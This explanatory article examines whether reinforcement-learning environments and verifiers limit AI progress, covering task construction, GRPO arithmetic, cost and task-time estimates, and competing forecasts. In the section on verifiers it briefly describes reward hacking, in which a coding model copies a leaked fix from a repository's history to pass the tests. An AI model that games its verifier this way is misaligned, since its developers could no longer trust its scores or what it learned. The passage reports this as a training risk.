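# Reinforcement learning environments and verifiers as a scarce input to AI training

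## What a training environment and a verifier are

In the training of large language models, an environment is software in which a model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug or finding the cheapest flat on a copy of a rental site. A verifier, or grader, scores the attempt, and the training program uses the score to adjust the model. This kind of training by trial and error is called reinforcement learning. Since 2024 it has become a major part of how AI companies build their best models, and an industry has grown up to supply the environments. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in and around that industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, call making environments and tasks "a key bottleneck" for further progress, though others think the bottleneck is elsewhere.

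### From existing text to scored tasks

A language model's first stage of training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. People have already written this text for their own reasons, and the token that actually comes next is the correct answer to each prediction. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its DeepSeek-V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using web pages and e-books. The model at the end of pretraining is called the base model.

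In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, so developers don't need to supply long example answers, only tasks and a way to tell a good attempt from a bad one. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) lists about 80,000 questions in mathematics, code, science and logic for this stage. The 26,000 mathematics questions average 122 tokens each, or about three million tokens in total, roughly one five-millionth of the pretraining text. They are useful because a program can check the answers. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it found their correctness hard to determine.

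Two releases made this kind of training central. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 averaged 74%, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o averaged 12%. Accuracy rose smoothly as OpenAI used more computing power for reinforcement learning, and the company said the constraints on scaling this up "differ substantially" from those of pretraining. OpenAI did not publish most of the method.

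Four months later, DeepSeek published a method that skipped the usual stage of training the base model to imitate human-written solutions and instead rewarded correct final answers in the right format. During training, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek concluded that the key was hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation. By the end of 2025, *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025), a report on an openly released model, described reinforcement learning with checkable rewards as the dominant way to improve a model after pretraining.

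### One coding task, taken apart

A coding task needs an environment, but a mathematics question hardly does, because the model only has to write an answer. The usual format for coding tasks comes from *SWE-bench*, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built to test models rather than train them.

The task begins with a repository (a software project's files and their history) at a commit, or saved snapshot, from just before a developer fixed a known bug. The model gets the bug report as a user wrote it, which averages about 195 words, and the whole codebase, which averages some 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. The developer's fix changed about 33 lines on average, so much of the work is finding where to make the change.

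The model needs tools to do that work. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) adapted the format for training in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, and gave the model a command-line terminal and a file editor. The model issues a command, reads the output and decides what to do next. The successful attempts they collected took about 19 such turns and 19,000 tokens.

The attempt is then scored by running tests. The developer who fixed the bug also wrote tests for the fix, which the model does not see while it works. At least one of these fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. Further tests, a median of 51 per task, check that whatever worked before still works. If all the tests pass, the attempt counts as a success and, in training, earns a reward of 1. Otherwise the reward is 0, even if most of the tests pass.

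The raw material for such tasks is public, but turning it into something a model can practise on takes labour. Pan and colleagues extracted 64,689 candidate tasks from 358 public projects, but none came with a setup in which the code would run. They picked 11 projects and installed the right versions of the supporting software, which took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time. In the end, 2,438 tasks passed validation. That is only about five minutes of human work per task, but a developer had already written the bug report, the fix and the tests for each one.

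In this example, the environment is the repository together with the operating system and tools that let the model act on it. The task is the bug report plus the means of scoring the result, and the verifier is the program that runs the tests. Barber and Denain warn that the vocabulary "isn't fully standardized". Some people use "environment" for a single container (a sealed package of software that behaves like a small computer) holding one task, and others use it for a whole collection of containers. A coding environment often holds just one task, while a copy of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds. The number of "environments" a company has bought or built therefore means little without the number of tasks in each. In academic work, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment by its possible states, the actions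 open to the model, the rule by which actions change the state, what the model can observe, and the reward, which makes the verifier part of the environment.

### Kinds of verifier

The simplest verifier compares a final answer with a known one. DeepSeek had its model put the answer to a mathematics question in a marked box, and a program checked it against the known answer. Even this takes some preparation, because one number can be written in many ways. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an open account of a large training run, describes using a language model to rewrite questions so that every answer became a whole number. Where the original answer was (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c. Because an exact-answer check looks only at the result, a model that reaches the right number by bad reasoning gets full marks.

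Unit tests, as in the bug-fixing task, run the model's code and check its behavior. Their reliability depends on how well they are written. DeepSeek could not get the original tests for several thousand competition problems, so it had an older model write candidate tests. DeepSeek discarded any test that known correct programs failed, then kept the remaining tests that caught known incorrect programs.

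Many office tasks change something rather than produce a number or a program, and for these the verifier can check the final state. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (Jiaxin Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a customer who wants to return a purchase. The model has to follow the shop's written policy, look up the order and issue a refund through the tools provided. The verifier then compares the shop's database with the state it should be in.

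Other tasks, such as writing a research summary or explaining why a server went down, have no single right result. A rubric breaks the judgement into a weighted list of criteria, which a person or, more often, another model applies. A model can also judge without a rubric, by scoring an answer or choosing the better of two. DeepSeek trained such a model on 66,000 pairs of answers to reward general helpfulness. In practice, one task can use several kinds of verifier. In the shop example, a database check can confirm the refund, but it may need a judge to assess whether the model told the customer the right things.

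According to Zhang, judges and rubrics are cheaper to write but easier to hack. Reward hacking means getting a high score from the verifier without doing what the task was meant to require. For example, a coding model might find the developer's fix among later commits in the repository's history and copy it. The copied fix passes the tests, so the model learns to look for leaked answers. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the first thing they want from an environment. DeepSeek used its preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in its final stage because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

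### The training loop

The best-known algorithm for this training is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek used for R1. One step of it goes like this:

1. The training program picks a batch of tasks, and the model attempts each one G times. Each complete attempt is a rollout, and G is the group size. DeepSeek used 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, so 512 rollouts.
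2. The verifier gives each rollout a reward, usually 1 or 0.
3. The program works out an advantage for each rollout, which measures how much better or worse it did than the other attempts at the same task: advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. The program changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. A cap limits how far a single step can push. The next step starts from the changed model.

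Suppose a model tries the bug fix eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each successful rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. The single score at the end does not separate useful steps from useless ones, so every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a successful attempt spent ten turns on an approach that didn't work, training reinforces those turns along with the rest.

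Bay and Yearick (2026) proved an exact formula for the size of the update in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If k of the G rollouts succeed, the update for that task points from the average failure towards the average success, and its strength is multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G, the standard deviation of the rewards. With eight rollouts, the multiplier is 0.5 when four succeed, 0.43 when two do and 0.33 when one does. It is zero when none or all of them succeed.

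### Which tasks a model can learn from

If every rollout fails, or every rollout succeeds, all the rewards equal the group mean, and the update has no better attempts to favour over worse ones. The model then learns nothing from the G attempts, despite the computing power used to generate them.

The chance that a group of G rollouts includes both successes and failures depends on the pass rate p, the share of the model's rollouts that the verifier accepts. All G rollouts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a group with both outcomes is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

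| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (or 99.9%) | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 2% (or 98%) | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 10% (or 90%) | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A task that the model solves one time in fifty is therefore workable if the trainer can run 64 rollouts per group. If the model solves it one time in a thousand, 94 out of 100 groups of that size are wasted. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the average number of rollouts needed to get both a success and a failure as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the pass rate. That comes to 3 rollouts at a pass rate of 50%, 50 at 2% and 1,000 at 0.1%.

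Industry rules of thumb fit this arithmetic. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. They also distrusted tasks with no successes because such tasks may be impossible. A buyer cannot tell a very hard task from a broken one unless a person has solved the task without seeing the answer.

Wasted groups are also common in real problem collections. Bay and Yearick used published results from 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, at each of 215,608 mathematics problems. They calculated that 44% of the problems would give no signal at a group size of 8, and that 17% would still give none at a group size of 64.

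The problem gets worse as the model improves during training. Yu and colleagues saw the share of questions with a perfect score keep rising during their run, so each batch held fewer useful ones. They discarded groups of answers that all got the same score and drew more questions until the batch was full. Adding this step raised their AIME score from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of the changes they added one after another. Senghaas and colleagues likewise dropped problems that their model always or never solved, and sorted the rest into easy, normal and hard pools as its solve rates changed. Filters like these keep uninformative tasks out of the update, but they use up tasks faster.

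The model learns nothing from a group whose rollouts all get the same score only if the training method compares rollouts within the group. Bay and Yearick mention a variant that scores each rollout against a fixed standard, so it gets an update even from such a group. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) proposes using more rollouts on hard tasks, which can restore a signal when the pass rate is low but not zero. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees also pointed out that tasks with a 0% pass rate become learnable after some training on other tasks.

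Still, a task is useful only to a particular model at a particular stage, and it stops being useful as the model gets better. Laboratories may drop a task before its signal vanishes. The same interviewee suggested discarding a task at a pass rate of about 70%, where a group of 64 attempts will almost certainly include both passes and failures and Bay and Yearick's multiplier is still over 90% of its maximum. The most likely reason is that the computing power would do more good on a harder task.

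Scores on SWE-bench have risen quickly. In 2023, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested resolved 1.96% of its issues. By January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 resolved 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a more reliable version of the benchmark, though the comparison is rough because the test sets and tools differ. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, already lists successors such as SWE-bench Pro, which was designed to have longer and harder problems.

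## The view that environments are now the scarce input

Tasks become less useful for training as a model improves, so a laboratory that keeps training needs a steady supply of new ones. Some people in the industry think this supply now limits AI progress more than computing power or algorithms do. Will DePue makes a very strong version of this claim in *A Stargate for Data*, writing that the speed at which AI automates the economy will be "directly rate-limited by our ability to collect data about it". His "data" includes private company records and experts' unwritten know-how as well as training tasks, but he counts hard reinforcement learning tasks among the things AI companies are running out of.

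### Why reinforcement learning lacks an internet

The AI researcher Kevin Lu has argued that the internet was the decisive input to pretraining and that reinforcement learning has no equivalent. DePue makes a similar argument and calls the text that people put online over several decades a "one-time civilizational subsidy". He estimates the useful public text at about 300 trillion tokens, roughly twenty times what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. The internet also held the mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers that got reinforcement learning started, but DePue says the hard problems are now running out.

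AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) make the same comparison in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, and add that companies have to construct most tasks from scratch. Coding has more free raw material than most fields, but they believe demand is so high that buyers have acquired defunct startups for their private code, which they can turn into environments. By their account, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from training after pretraining. This is good evidence that such training matters, but weaker evidence that tasks are the scarce part of it, because OpenAI was increasing the computing power for reinforcement learning over the same period.

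Reinforcement learning on ordinary web text might also ease a shortage of data. Morris (2025), in *How to scale RL to 10^26 FLOPs*, agrees that reinforcement learning needs more data, but calls the current approach of scaling many environments at once "messy and complicated". He proposes using reinforcement learning to train models to predict the next token of web text, so that they learn to reason from all kinds of writing. The text, already used in pretraining, would also provide the correct answers for this training. If this worked well, reinforcement learning would have a data source on the scale of the web, though predicting text gives a model no practice in operating software.

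### The GPT-3 comparison

The most detailed case for the scarcity view comes from Mechanize, which builds environments and sells them to the leading AI laboratories. Its founders previously worked at Epoch AI. The company has an interest in persuading laboratories to buy more environments and pay more for them, but it has published enough of its arithmetic for others to check.

*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) starts from a change that OpenAI's GPT-3 brought about in 2020. Before GPT-3, developers usually pretrained a model on general text and then trained it further, or fine-tuned it, for each task. GPT-3, a much larger model, could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, and it often beat models fine-tuned for that task.

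Barnett and colleagues think reinforcement learning is still at the earlier stage. Laboratories train models on narrow tasks in a few environments, and the models then perform poorly in unfamiliar settings. They expect training on thousands of varied environments to produce models that adapt quickly to new tasks. The Decoder's article *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* reports that Mechanize's founders also cite the "bitter lesson" of AI research, the observation that methods relying on more data and computing power eventually beat hand-designed ones.

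This view depends mainly on transfer, meaning improvement on work that differs from the training tasks. Transfer is plausible because a model trained on a handful of environments can score well by learning the quirks of each, while a model trained on thousands should do better by learning habits that work in all of them. But GPT-3 is a single precedent, and its training text already touched on almost everything people write about, whereas a collection of environments covers only what someone has built.

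### Six thousand years of tasks

Barnett and colleagues also estimated how much material this training would need. They measured it in task-time, the time a skilled person would take to do the tasks in a training set. They assumed DeepSeek-R1 trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, that is three million minutes, or 5.7 years of nonstop work, which they round to six. They estimated that this stage of training used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps).

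Each minute of task-time therefore used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. To match the pretraining compute of a leading model in mid-2025, reinforcement learning would need about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times as much as R1 used. At the same rate, that would take about 6,000 years of task-time. Barnett and colleagues give 10,000 years as the likely order of magnitude. For comparison, they estimate that a person would need tens of thousands of years to write the 300 billion tokens of GPT-3's training text.

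The calculation comes down to one relation:

task-time needed = compute budget × human time per task ÷ (rollouts per task × passes through the tasks × compute per rollout)

Barnett and colleagues assume that future runs will use the same group size as R1 and the same number of epochs, or passes through the tasks. They admit that there is little data on either. They also need compute per rollout to grow in step with the human time per task. The answer moves a lot when these inputs change:

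| Inputs | Task-time for 6 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Mechanize's own figures | 5,700 years |
| Ten minutes per problem, same rollouts | 11,400 years |
| Twice as many passes through the tasks | 2,900 years |
| Four times as many rollouts per task | 1,400 years |
| R1 trained on 208,000 problems | 2,000 years |
| R1 trained on 80,000 problems | 760 years |
| R1 used 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 23,000 years |
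| R1 trained on 80,000 problems and used 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 3,000 years |

The last four rows are there because DeepSeek's own figures differ from Mechanize's. In *DeepSeek-R1*, 600,000 is the approximate number of reasoning examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions. There are only about 80,000 checkable questions. The 80,000 figure is uncertain, because DeepSeek also reports a run of 10,400 steps with 32 questions each. It says this run made 1.6 passes through the question set, which implies a set of about 208,000.

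Mechanize's compute figure also looks too high. DeepSeek reports about 142,000 hours on H800 chips for its two reinforcement learning runs. An H800 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so those hours could supply no more than about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Chips in real training runs fall well short of their peak, and at 30% of peak the total would be 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This error and the inflated problem count shift the estimate in opposite directions, so Mechanize's order of magnitude may still be right, but the inputs are too uncertain to confirm it.

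Still, extra passes over the same tasks can use only part of a thousandfold increase in compute, because tasks become less useful with repetition. Larger groups of rollouts help mainly with hard tasks. Longer rollouts could use far more compute, but only if someone supplies tasks that need them.

These years also count every hour, including nights and weekends, so Mechanize's 5,700 years are 50 million hours, or 25,000 working years of 2,000 hours each. Barnett and colleagues compare their 10,000 years to the labour behind the video game GTA V or Windows Server 2008, each of which took about 10,000 years of human effort by the estimates they cite. If those estimates are in ordinary working years, as seems likely, the 10,000-year training set would hold more than four times as much work as either project.

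### Replication training

To supply so many tasks, Barnett and colleagues propose replication training, in which a model rebuilds software that already exists. Each task includes a detailed specification and a reference implementation, which is a working copy of the original program. The model writes its own version, and the verifier checks whether the two programs behave identically.

Suppose the original program is a small tool that computes hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. The verifier could give both programs the same thousand files and accept the attempt only if every hash matched. Nobody would have to work out the correct hashes by hand, because the original program produces them. Barnett and colleagues would start with simple tools like this and move on to websites, professional software and games.

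This approach is attractive because people have already written the software for their own purposes, just as they had written the text on the web. The tasks can also be very long. Barnett and colleagues envision programs of 10,000 lines and projects that would take a person a month. To complete them, a model would have to follow instructions exactly, notice its earlier mistakes and keep going when something breaks.

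Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that writing thorough tests still takes a lot of engineering, and that a program that matches the original on a thousand files may differ on the next one. They also doubt that this training would teach management or planning outside software. Programmers seldom need an exact copy of existing software, except when they move a program to a new system or replace an old one. A model may also have seen a public program's code during pretraining and simply recall it, which is one reason to prefer obscure programs.

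Mechanize's production is much slower than the plan would require. The company tells job applicants that one engineer typically takes about a week to make a task. Most of that time goes into making the grader robust and fair, even though AI agents already write most of the code. Fifty million hours of task-time would require about 310,000 tasks if each took a person a month to complete. At fifty tasks per engineer per year, building them would take about 6,000 engineer-years. If each task took a person only a day to complete, building enough of them would take 125,000 engineer-years. Mechanize has around 35 staff. It expects to automate more of the process, but also expects tasks to become complex enough to need teams of engineers.

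### Why expensive training might call for expensive tasks

Two months later, the founders wrote about the price of tasks rather than their quantity. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) predicted that within about a year labs would be spending a few thousand dollars per task to train their flagship models.

They began with the cost of using a task. An attempt at a SWE-bench Verified task ran to about 20,000 tokens, but in their experience the most advanced training tasks already took about 100,000. Epoch AI had observed lengths growing fivefold a year, which pointed to 500,000 tokens a year later. They priced these at $15 per million, the amount that the AI company xAI charged for output from its Grok 4 model, and assumed 64 rollouts per task:

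500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 rollouts = $480 per task per run

Laboratories reuse tasks in research and later training runs. If a task is used five times, the compute for it comes to $2,400. The same calculation with 100,000 tokens gives $480, which is consistent with the claim that paying much less than $500 per task was already inefficient in August 2025.

Erdil and colleagues then argue that data and compute are complementary, meaning each is worth more when there is more of the other. They compare a laboratory that spends $2,400 of compute on a $100 task to someone putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari. They expect laboratories to move from computer-generated tasks and low-paid contractors towards experts who spend months building knowledge of a field.

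The formula for task-time partly reconciles this emphasis on quality with the June essay's call for enormous scale. The more compute each task uses, the fewer tasks it takes to use up a budget. At $480 per task, $100 million of compute would pay for one run on about 208,000 tasks.

The $2,400 figure is probably too high for most tasks. DeepSeek-R1 used a group size of 16, not the 64 that Erdil and colleagues attribute to it, and using 16 would cut the lifetime cost to $600. The token price also includes the seller's margin. Erdil and colleagues defend it as an opportunity cost, since a company that uses its chips for training can't use them to sell tokens at that price. This holds only if the company has enough customers to buy the extra tokens without a price cut. If the true cost were a third of the list price, the lifetime cost would fall from $2,400 to $800, or to $200 with a group size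 of 16. Some hard tasks would cost much more, especially if several copies of a model worked on them together.

The inference from complementarity to similar spending on both inputs is weaker. Suppose the value of training on a task is proportional to q^a × c^b, where q is the money spent on the task's quality and c is the money spent on compute. Each input makes the other more valuable, as Erdil and colleagues say. But the best way to divide a budget is in the ratio a to b, so the two amounts should be equal only if a and b are. If a were 0.1 and b were 0.9, a laboratory spending $2,400 on compute should spend about $267 on the task's quality. Their Ferrari example illustrates this too, because even the best tyres cost a small fraction of the price of the car.

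In this model, spending on tasks should still rise in proportion to spending on compute, as Erdil and colleagues predict. A laboratory can't work out the starting ratio from complementarity alone, because it depends on how much a model's results improve with better tasks, which someone would have to measure. DePue writes that laboratories should invest equally in data and compute, but he expects spending of hundreds of billions of dollars on data and trillions on compute.

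Total spending has moved in the predicted direction. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that the AI company Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year, although that does not give a price per task. Higher spending would not necessarily accelerate progress, since, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects, better environments are already part of the trend.

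### Whether today's algorithms are enough

Sholto Douglas, who was working on scaling reinforcement learning at Anthropic, went further in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* He said that even if algorithms stopped improving, which he did not expect, the existing ones could automate white-collar work "provided you have enough of the right kinds of data". His colleague Trenton Bricken thought this would happen even if developers had to "hand spoon every single task to the model". They reasoned that collecting the data would cost very little compared with the salaries paid for the work. Douglas and Patel are both investors in Mechanize, so Douglas's support for the view is not independent of the company's.

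Douglas was confident because reinforcement learning had already worked well where there was a clear signal of success. It had produced expert performance in competitive programming and mathematics, and earlier systems had learned to play Go and chess better than any person. He saw nothing in the method that would stop it from adding new abilities in other areas. But his claim is hard to test because of the words "the right kinds". If a model trained on a million accounting tasks still made a poor accountant, a defender could say that they were the wrong tasks. To be testable, the claim would have to specify how many tasks a model needs to learn an occupation and how much practice on one task improves performance on others.

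DePue's main evidence for a similar claim is that AI systems tend to be weakest where data is private, expensive or missing. He thinks models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at software engineering if they had the same coverage in training. Douglas himself, however, says software came first because code is easy to check. Software has both good coverage and easy checking, so we can't tell from its success which mattered more. If checking mattered more, thousands of new legal tasks would help less than thousands of coding tasks did, unless someone also found a good way to grade the legal tasks.

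Douglas also described a trade-off between paying people to give a model detailed guidance and paying for computing power so that it can make more attempts. He said that with a good enough reward at the end, the model would eventually succeed. Companies were then spending much more on compute than on human data. As a rough indication, he noted that the chip maker Nvidia had far higher revenue than Scale AI, a supplier of training data. If so, compute can replace some of the human work, which complicates Mechanize's argument that spending on the two should rise together. More attempts can replace intermediate hints, at some expense, but they cannot make up for a verifier that rewards the wrong result.

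## The view that better environments are already part of the trend

Companies can spend far more on environments without AI progress getting faster. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) that this is the likely outcome. He disagrees with people who told him that companies had so far increased the computing power for reinforcement learning but used poor environments, so capabilities would jump once they got good ones. Greenblatt thinks companies were already getting better environments in late 2024 and 2025, and that these explain a substantial part of the progress in that period. If so, the trend already includes the effect of improving environments, and companies need further improvements just to stay on it.

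### Why a big advance need not cause a jump

Greenblatt sees the straight lines on charts of AI progress as the sum of many hard-won advances. Because similar advances produced the trend so far, new ones usually continue it, though many look big enough to break it to people inside a company. He would see a lack of promising new ideas as a bad sign for progress.

Greenblatt expects the quality of environments to be a big driver of progress over the next year or two, though probably not the biggest, but he doubts that better environments will push progress above its usual rate. Suppose they account for a third of each year's progress. Total progress would then be a third faster if environments improved twice as fast and nothing else changed, and a third slower if they stopped improving. So Mechanize could be right that environments are very valuable even if Greenblatt is right about the trend.

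He does think trends can break, and counts perhaps two massive breaks in about twenty years. The first was deep learning at scale, starting with the image-recognition network AlexNet. The second, which he is less sure about, was generative pretraining, starting with GPT-1. That is about one break a decade, though he would also accept one every seven years or every twenty. He thinks reinforcement learning and reasoning models probably put 2025 somewhat above trend, but were not a break on that scale.

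### Replies to objections

Companies may have paid little attention to the quality of environments until recently, in which case most of the gains are still to come. Greenblatt answers that improving environments would take resources from other work that was probably almost as useful. Companies have always moved resources to whatever looked most promising, and the trend already reflects those moves. His answer would fail if environments were a much better use of resources than the alternatives and companies had barely begun to benefit. He calls this "a pretty specific hypothesis" without much public support. But companies rarely publish what they gain from an extra dollar spent on environments, so there is little public evidence against it either.

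Progress might also jump once AI systems can build good environments themselves. In 2025, Greenblatt guessed that this was about three years away, but he sees no reason to expect a sharp threshold. He expects AI to help people build mediocre environments before it can do the work alone, so the effect should grow gradually. He accepts that the feedback loop, in which AI builds environments that train better AI, could eventually make progress faster than exponential. One reader of the Redwood Research essay asked why he didn't give this loop more weight, since he expected substantial gains from automating the work.

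Other people blame botched training runs and expect fast progress once companies stop making mistakes. Greenblatt agrees that the largest runs often go wrong, but he expects this to continue because companies get only one or a few attempts at each scale before they move to a bigger one. He also doubts that fixing the mistakes could increase effective compute (computing power adjusted for how efficiently a company uses it) more than fourfold. If a large run wasted more than three quarters of its compute, the company could instead train at a quarter of the size until it had solved the problems. He estimates that a fourfold gain is only about half a year of progress.

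Greenblatt treats better verifiers the same way. OpenAI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad led to rumours of a breakthrough in checking answers. He guessed that the breakthrough was real but worth less than three months of progress on software tasks. He reasoned that many ways of checking written proofs would not help with software, and that Google DeepMind had done about as well, probably without the same advance.

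### What a billion dollars would buy

Greenblatt also worked out what companies could afford. He thought OpenAI might spend around $30 billion in 2025 and Anthropic about $6 billion, and that giving a twentieth of this to environments "seems non-crazy". That would be $1.5 billion for OpenAI and $300 million for Anthropic. He used $1 billion as a round figure, which would buy:

- 10 million environments at $100 each,
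- 1 million at $1,000 each, or
- 100,000 at $10,000 each.

$100 pays for about an hour of a decent software engineer's time. At that rate, the week a Mechanize engineer spends on one task costs about $4,000, and the 310,000 month-long tasks in Mechanize's plan would cost about $1.2 billion. A large company could pay that, though it might struggle to find enough engineers. Greenblatt also expects companies to make many similar environments in a batch, which would justify more labour on each batch.

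He estimated that training on a hard software task might take 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 in compute. He thought it could be reasonable to spend a similar order of magnitude on the environment itself. Mechanize's equivalent figure for compute was $2,400.

A commenter on the Redwood Research essay thought Greenblatt's estimate was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred. The commenter assumed about 100 training steps with 100 rollouts each, for a total of 10,000 rollouts, which would cost $1,000 to $10,000 at Greenblatt's prices. But training normally spreads rollouts over many tasks, so a single task would get all 10,000 only if every step used it. In one of DeepSeek's runs, each question got about 26 rollouts on average. Greenblatt was pricing a single task, so both estimates could be right if the commenter meant an environment that holds many tasks.

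The price per rollout is harder to defend. Mechanize assumed $7.50 for a long software task. In reply to readers, Greenblatt attributed the difference partly to the seller's margin and partly to the many smaller tasks in a training set. He accepted that the gap narrows for the hardest tasks. He still expected companies to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on compute for reinforcement learning, because they already have a large-scale process for buying compute and can't expand environment spending both quickly and effectively. This is close to saying that good environments are scarce. Greenblatt and Mechanize disagree more about how much good environments will speed up progress than about how hard they are to get.

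### Progress since the forecast

Greenblatt had recently made a testable forecast using the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model is predicted to complete with 50% probability. METR times skilled people on most of its tasks, then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes.

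At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought a rapid scale-up of reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by that summer. When this did not happen, he lowered his expectations in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The horizon had doubled about every 135 days so far that year, but he thought o3 might have caused a one-time bump. He forecast that it would double about every 170 days over the next two years, which would bring a horizon of two working weeks around the start of 2028.

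Measured progress was faster. In November 2026, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update that added much longer tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports the update's findings that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Greenblatt had already raised his figure for 2025 in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026).

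| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as Greenblatt saw it in 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024, same source | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025 up to GPT-5, same source | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Greenblatt's forecast for the next two years | 170 days | 4.4 times |
| All of 2025, Greenblatt's later figure | 3.5 months | 11 times |
| METR's update of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

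If the horizon had doubled every 170 days from GPT-5's result, as Greenblatt expected, it would have reached about 15 hours by late November 2026 and 40 hours, a working week, in July 2027. Models reached 40 hours about eight months earlier, and the horizon doubled about 1.5 times as fast as he expected.

However, most of the speed-up had happened by the end of 2025. The later figures for 2025 and 2026 are almost the same, so the horizon data show a faster trend than the one he extrapolated but little further acceleration. This undermines his choice of 170 days more than his idea that new advances keep a trend going.

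Long horizons are also hard to measure. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its older set of tasks. METR (2026) had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in that set that took eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that stretches all the horizons equally leaves their growth rate unchanged. METR may also have used stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that the analysis could not test.

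The measured gains may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Greenblatt's forecast was about METR's tasks or similar ones, so these figures do not make it correct, but they limit what the faster trend means for the economy.

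Broad indices combine scores from many benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores on Epoch AI's public index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores rank the models but don't show how fast models are improving. The clearest evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used Anthropic's own version of the index and included unreleased models.

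METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates that capabilities overall sped up by a factor of about 1.3 to 3. He adds that Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Both estimates are higher than Greenblatt's, but the evidence for continuing acceleration comes mainly from one company's internal models. From public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and that its rate otherwise stayed the same.

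### What caused the faster progress

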